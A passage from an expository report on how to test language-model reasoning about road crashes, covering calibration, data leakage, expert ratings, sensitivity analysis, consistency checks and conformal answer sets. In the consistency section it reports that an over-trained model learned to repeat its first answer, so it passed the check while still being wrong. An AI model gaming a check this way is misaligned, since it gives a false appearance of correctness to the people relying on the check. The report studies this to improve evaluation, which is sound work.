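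If the model outputs probabilities, the researcher needs many such crashes. The car should stop in about 70% of the crashes where the model gives it a 70% chance of stopping. Statisticians call this *calibration*, and it is not enough. If reaction times vary evenly from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, a model could output 47% for every crash and be perfectly calibrated without using the throw distance, which should raise the probability in some crashes and lower it in others. The researcher therefore also has to check whether the model gives higher probabilities to the crashes in which the car does stop.

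A good score shows that the model can infer hidden conditions when events follow the simulator's rules, but real drivers and pedestrians may not follow those rules. A model trained on data from the same simulator could score almost perfectly and then repeat the simulator's errors when analyzing a real crash.

Staged tests with real cars, tyres and roads can check the physics in a model's answer. A driving robot could approach a dummy at 70, brake 1.9 seconds after the dummy appears, and then repeat the run at 60. This would not test the assumed reaction time.

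The choice of tests matters too. Kovaceva and colleagues compared simulations of an emergency braking system with track tests of a prototype. The table shows how often the car avoided the collision in some of the situations they studied.

| Situation | Simulated crashes avoided | Track tests avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Car turns left across an oncoming cyclist | 112 of 131 (85%) | 3 of 3 |
| Cyclist crosses from the left | 142 of 216 (66%) | 13 of 13 |
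| Cyclist crosses from the right | 124 of 244 (51%) | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian crosses from the right | 156 of 342 (46%) | 4 of 4 |
| Car turns right across a cyclist going the same way | 53 of 143 (37%) | 6 of 6 |

In the last row, the chance of six straight successes would be only about 1 in 400 if the prototype's true success rate were 37%. The simulation may have been too pessimistic, but the tests may also have been easier than the crashes, because they were run at only 10 and 15 km/h. Kovaceva and colleagues note that dummies are expensive and fragile, so projects have a reason to run only the tests they expect the car to pass. Such tests cannot show where a method starts to fail. For the invented crash, the most informative tests would use reaction times just below and just above 1.8 seconds, where the answer changes.

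### Predicting results that nobody knows yet

Researchers can test a model's prediction about a policy against later crashes. Suppose a model predicts a crash modification factor of 0.80 for a camera programme, and the camera sites then have 80 crashes where the empirical Bayes method expected 100. The observed ratio is also 0.80, but chance variation in the 80 crashes alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.98, so predictions of 0.65 and 0.95 would also have passed. The later study can also be wrong. At the Connecticut bends, a simple before-after comparison would probably have favoured a model that overstated the benefit.

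Past evaluations would provide plenty of test cases, but their results may be in a model's training data. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) audited this problem in forecasts about cancer trials. Four models estimated each trial's probability of completion. Fezzi scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

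| Trials and information given | AUC of the four models |
|---|---|
| 675 past trials, full record | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| The same trials, without the number of patients | 0.72 to 0.90 |
| 136 trials with outcomes from December 2025 onwards, without the number of patients | 0.57 to 0.72 |

The models could partly infer the answer from the number of patients, because the registry replaces the planned number with the actual one, which tends to be low if a trial stopped early. The models also recognised many of the trials. When they were shown only the design, they returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. The trials in the last row had no final outcome before December 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data end.

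Memory may not explain the whole drop. Claude Opus 5.5 has more recent training data than GPT-5.5, so memory would have widened its lead on trials whose outcomes only its training data could have included. Instead, it led by 0.01 on those trials and by 0.24 on trials whose outcomes neither model's training data could have included. The comparison is rough because the second group had only 43 trials.

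In other fields, models have done about as well on new data. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) found almost no change in how well models ranked drug targets after their training cutoffs. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five language models on six datasets released after their cutoffs, three of them about bike-share and bus services. The models predicted about as well as the best conventional machine learning methods, although those services had published similar data for years. Whether memory inflates a score depends on the task, so nobody can assume the answer for road safety.

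Road data can also reveal results. If a city removed ineffective cameras before listing its camera sites, a site's presence on the list would suggest that its camera had worked. The safest test is to record the prediction and the exact model version before the crashes happen.

A correct average does not show that a model's answers for individual crashes are correct. In the earlier trial with collision rates of 10% at 70 km/h and 4% at 60, at least 60% of the collisions at 70 would have been avoided at 60. If a model's probabilities of avoidance average 40% over a large random sample of those collisions, many of them must be too low. But a model that answers 60% for every collision would pass this check, and so would one that confidently labels the wrong 60% as avoidable.

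### Agreement with experts

Comparing the model's answer with a crash investigator's reconstruction of the same crash is more direct, as long as the investigator does not see the model's answer first. Disagreement can expose a misread skid mark or a physics error. Agreement is harder to interpret because both may rely on the same assumption. If the model and two engineers all use the usual reaction time of 1.5 seconds, they could all be wrong about the counterfactual crash even though they agree.

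Some agreement also happens by chance. If a model and an expert each blame the driver in 90% of crashes, they will agree in 82% of them even if their answers are unrelated.

An easier method is to ask experts to judge the model's answer. Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) did this in *Advanced Crash Causation Analysis for Freeway Safety*, using a version of Llama 3 they had trained on findings from 226 studies of freeway crashes. The model received coded facts about a crash, the traffic and nearby events such as roadworks, then named a cause and explained it. Six traffic safety researchers each rated its answers for six crashes. They accepted the cause in 32 of the 36 ratings (88.9%) and the explanation in 31 (86.1%).

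Abdelrahman and colleagues conclude that the model's results are "reliable and insightful". But respondents to the questionnaire judged whether each cause was reasonable and matched the literature. There was no known correct cause for comparison. The model had learned from that literature, so a match is not surprising.

In one example, the record listed speeding and aggressive driving, and the model named these as the cause. As the researchers describe it, the model's explanation also mentions sudden braking or changing lanes without signalling. The listed inputs have no field for either. An expert might accept the explanation because aggressive drivers do such things, but nothing in those inputs shows that this driver did.

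Ratings of this kind measure plausibility, and a false answer can be plausible. An expert who saw only "alcohol" and "rear-end collision" on a form would probably rate alcohol as a plausible cause, even if the drunk driver had been waiting at a red light when the other car hit him.

A better rating study would include some explanations the organisers know are wrong, perhaps from simulated crashes. If the experts accepted those almost as often as the correct ones, their approval would be poor evidence that an explanation is true. Ratings can still show whether an explanation is clear, which was the third question in the freeway study.

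### Changing what nobody recorded

A *sensitivity analysis* varies an uncertain assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. The main unknown in the invented crash is the reaction time, and a road test may not give the exact friction at the moment of the crash. The table shows the probability that the car would have stopped from 60, given that it hit the pedestrian at 70. All reaction times from 0.5 seconds to the stated maximum are assumed to be equally likely before considering the collision.

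| Friction | Reaction times up to 2.0 s | Up to 2.5 s | Up to 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 62% | 42% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 47% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 52% | 28% |

The range of reaction times matters much more than the friction. At any of these frictions, the lower speed would probably have prevented the collision if the maximum reaction time is 2.0 seconds, but probably not if it is 3.5 seconds. In the middle column, whether the probability exceeds 50% depends on the friction. A court would learn more from this table than from a single figure of 47%, but it would still need evidence about how quickly drivers react in such situations, or about this driver, to decide which column is right.

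An analyst can check a language model in the same way, by stating each assumption in the prompt and then changing it. If the answer stays the same when the maximum reaction time rises from 2.0 to 3.5 seconds, the model is not using that information properly.

For a policy effect, the main worry is usually an unmeasured confounder. Suppose a study finds that streets with cameras have 20% fewer collisions than similar streets without them, a ratio of 0.80. The data leave out speed humps, which, let us assume, cut collisions by 40% whether or not there is a camera. If the share of streets with humps is p₁ among the camera streets and p₀ among the others, the humps alone would produce a ratio of

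(1 − 0.4p₁) / (1 − 0.4p₀).

If 30% of the camera streets and 10% of the others have humps, the humps alone would produce a ratio of 0.92. Dividing 0.80 by 0.92 leaves 0.87, so the cameras' effect is a reduction of 13%. If 60% of the camera streets have humps, the humps alone would produce a ratio of 0.79, which is enough to explain the whole difference. The city can then count the humps. The formula also works for a confounder that nobody has identified, but the analyst then has to guess how common and how strong it might be.

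A stable result is reassuring only about the assumptions the analyst varied. Kovaceva and colleagues varied the weight given to track tests from zero to ten times that of a simulated crash. The estimated reduction in deaths rose only from 78% to 79%, while the reduction in serious injuries among cyclists rose from 73% to 80%. Using other statistical methods mostly made little difference. But their simulations did not include a driver, and the choice of driver model can change such estimates considerably.

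### Changing a fact and changing it back

*Double counterfactual consistency* can be checked without knowing the correct answer. In the version that *Better Think Thrice* proposes, a model answers a question, changes one fact and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The model is consistent if its first and third answers match.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. The model Phi-4 correctly calculates that 25 were OLED. It then supposes that five more of the 40 were smart TVs, which leaves 20 OLED sets, and undoes that change to return to 25. In another example, Phi-4 correctly finds that a tube contained 14 balls, but when it tries to undo its change, it also alters the number of stuffed animals and gets 16, so a correct first answer can still fail the check.

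The researchers tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On school maths problems, most models were accurate more often than consistent. The reverse was generally true on questions about short Python programs. Both measures were low on competition maths problems.

The check can also act as a filter that rejects inconsistent answers and makes the model try again. The models needed 3.97 attempts on average to reach agreement. The filter improved accuracy on maths problems with an added condition and on those with irrelevant information, except that on the latter the Qwen models did better when the prompt contained instructions but no worked examples. On altered Python problems, it helped the Llama models but made some others worse. On ordinary school maths, it added little or nothing to the benefit of seeing worked examples.

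A consistent model can still be wrong. In one problem, Sherry is 25, Sydney is twice as old as Sherry, and Randolph is five years older than Sydney. The answer is Randolph's age if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and 0 otherwise. He is only five years older, so the correct answer is 0. Llama 3.2 3B compared 63 with Randolph's age rather than with the age difference, decided that 55 was at least 63, and answered 55. After changing the rule, it answered that the age could not be determined. It then failed to change the rule back, but it passed the check because it answered 55 again.

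The researchers had deliberately trained this model for too long with consistency as the reward, and it seems to have learned to repeat its first answer, which is easy when it writes all three answers in one response. Asking the three questions separately prevents this copying but takes more computation.

Crash analysis has a further problem that asking the questions separately would not solve. Suppose a model predicts that the car hits the pedestrian at 70, stops in time from 60, and hits him when the speed is changed back to 70. The first and third answers agree, but the crash already showed that the car hit him at 70. The lawyer needs the answer for 60, which the check does not compare with anything. A model can pass whether it assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and answers "stops" or assumes 1.9 seconds and answers "hits". The check can therefore give good reason to distrust a model,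 but it cannot establish what would have happened at 60.

### A set of answers with a guarantee

When several answers fit the evidence, a system can return all the likely ones. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, developed *conformal counterfactual generation* to do this and tested it on a simulated mobile phone network. An operator types a request, such as a number of users and a traffic load, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, turns it into network settings. After the network has run, the model writes a report on data speeds and delays. The operator then asks what report a different request would have produced.

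The system first uses a neural network to infer the hidden conditions of the actual run from its settings and results, a step called abduction. The language model then acts on the new request, reusing the random numbers it used for its original choices. A simulator runs the new settings under the inferred conditions, and the language model writes a new report.

The "real" network in this study was a detailed computer emulation, so Farzaneh and colleagues could run it again with the new request and the same random seed to get the true counterfactual report. They compared their method with two kinds of fresh run that ignored what had happened the first time. In each of 100 cases, GPT-4 judged which report was closest to the true one.

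| Method | Error in data speed | Error in delay | Chosen as closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulator with inferred conditions | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Fresh run of the detailed network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Fresh run of the simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

The simplified simulator did better than a new run of the detailed network because it used evidence from the original event. A new run answers the interventional question, however realistic the network is.

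The system produces a set of reports by repeating the process with different samples of the hidden conditions. It keeps a report that has a high enough quality score and is not too similar to those already in the set. It stops when the best report in the set passes a second quality threshold.

The guarantee comes from choosing these thresholds on *calibration cases*, for which the researchers know the true report. A failure is a case in which no report in the set is close enough to the true one. If a choice of thresholds produces N failures in n cases, the researchers calculate

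p = Σ C(n, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to N,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. This is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were ε. They accept only thresholds for which p is very small, with a stricter requirement when they try many. If no thresholds qualify, the system returns no answer. Otherwise, with a confidence that the user chooses beforehand, the failure rate on new cases is at most ε.

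Farzaneh and colleagues used 150 cases for calibration and 150 for testing. The failure rate followed the chosen limit closely, and the system generated fewer unnecessary reports than one that always generated a fixed number. In further tests with a limit of 50%, adding calibration cases mostly reduced the number of unnecessary reports, and a more realistic simulator gave more accurate answers. A court would want a limit far below 50%. Another language model decided which reports were close enough, so the guarantee depends on that model's judgement.

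For the invented crash, the set might contain "stops" and "hits at 18 km/h". A set that includes both outcomes of a yes-or-no question always contains the true one, so a guarantee is useful only if the sets are often smaller. A range of possible impact speeds would be more informative.

Calibration is the main obstacle. It requires crashes that someone can run again with the same driver, pedestrian and road, which is possible only in simulation and some staged tests. The guarantee would apply only to crashes like those in the calibration set, so an agency that calibrated the system on simulated daytime crashes would have no guarantee for real crashes at night. Even for crashes like those in the set, the guarantee limits the average failure rate but does not give the probability that a particular answer is correct. Extracting facts from a crash report is easier to calibrate, because a person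 can look up the correct answer, such as the length of a skid mark, in the text.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a system answers 5% of cases wrongly. The probability that it answers all of 59 randomly drawn cases correctly is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. With 58 cases, it would be 5.1%. It therefore takes 59 cases without an error to show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. This is the formula above with no failures and ε set to 5%.

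The number of cases needed rises quickly if the test finds errors or the standard is stricter. Showing an error rate below 5% takes 93 cases with one error and 124 with two. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 cases without an error. Testing several versions of a system also requires more cases. If researchers try ten sets of thresholds and divide the 5% risk of a false pass equally among them, each set needs 104 cases without an error to show a rate below 5%.

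By this standard, six crashes are very few. Even if the freeway model had been right about six randomly drawn crashes, its true error rate could have been as high as 39%. Running the same crash repeatedly does not solve this. In the main test of the system that chose event data recordings, the models made no errors in 585 runs, 15 for each of the 39 harder crashes. The sample size is still 39, so if those crashes were a random sample of hard cases, the result would rule out only error rates above 7.4%.

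The cases also have to come from the agency's own future workload, or something close to it. Testing a claim about pedestrian crashes requires 59 pedestrian crashes, not 59 crashes of all kinds. Someone must be able to recognise an error, so the calculation works for reading reports, sorting them and answering questions about simulated crashes, but not for counterfactual answers about real crashes.

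An error rate below 5% may not be good enough either. Suppose a model searches 10,000 reports for crashes in which a parked vehicle hid the pedestrian. It keeps 1,000, of which 600 are relevant, and rejects the other 9,000. If a person checks 59 of the rejected reports at random and finds no mistakes, the model could still have missed up to 450 relevant reports, more than 40% of all the relevant ones.

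### Evidence for each use

How much evidence a model's answer needs depends on how someone will use it. Guidance on simulating new vehicle safety systems supports this general idea. In *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment*, Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues describe the work of P.E.A.R.S., a group of 31 organisations that contributes to International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents. They advise researchers to define the purpose of an assessment first, choose baseline cases that match it, and document where the data came from and how they selected the cases. One example of a suitably precise question specifies the system, the share of cars that have it, the type of crash, the kind of road, the outcome, the region and the year.

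Wimmer and colleagues write that the same methods can be used for changes to roads and speed limits, but they study simulation, not language models or legal responsibility. For countermeasures, the Federal Highway Administration advises reading the research behind a crash modification factor, which also supports asking for more than a rating. Uddin and colleagues measured agreement with engineers' choices, but that agreement would not meet this standard.

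The table below is a proposal for applying these principles to language models, not an official standard.

| Use of the model's answer | Evidence needed | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raising hypotheses | A person confirms that the stated facts are in the record, and tests the idea on other data before anyone acts on it | A plausible explanation |
| Sorting cases for review | Error rates on a random sample of the agency's own cases, including those the model set aside | A benchmark score or results from another agency |
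| Choosing countermeasures | An estimated effect on crashes at comparable sites, with checks for regression to the mean and unmeasured confounders | Agreement with engineers' usual choices |
| Assigning responsibility | A reconstruction of the particular crash by a method tested on known answers, with a conclusion that holds across all reasonable assumptions, and a person's judgement about the legal duties involved | Expert approval, consistency or a guarantee about average error |
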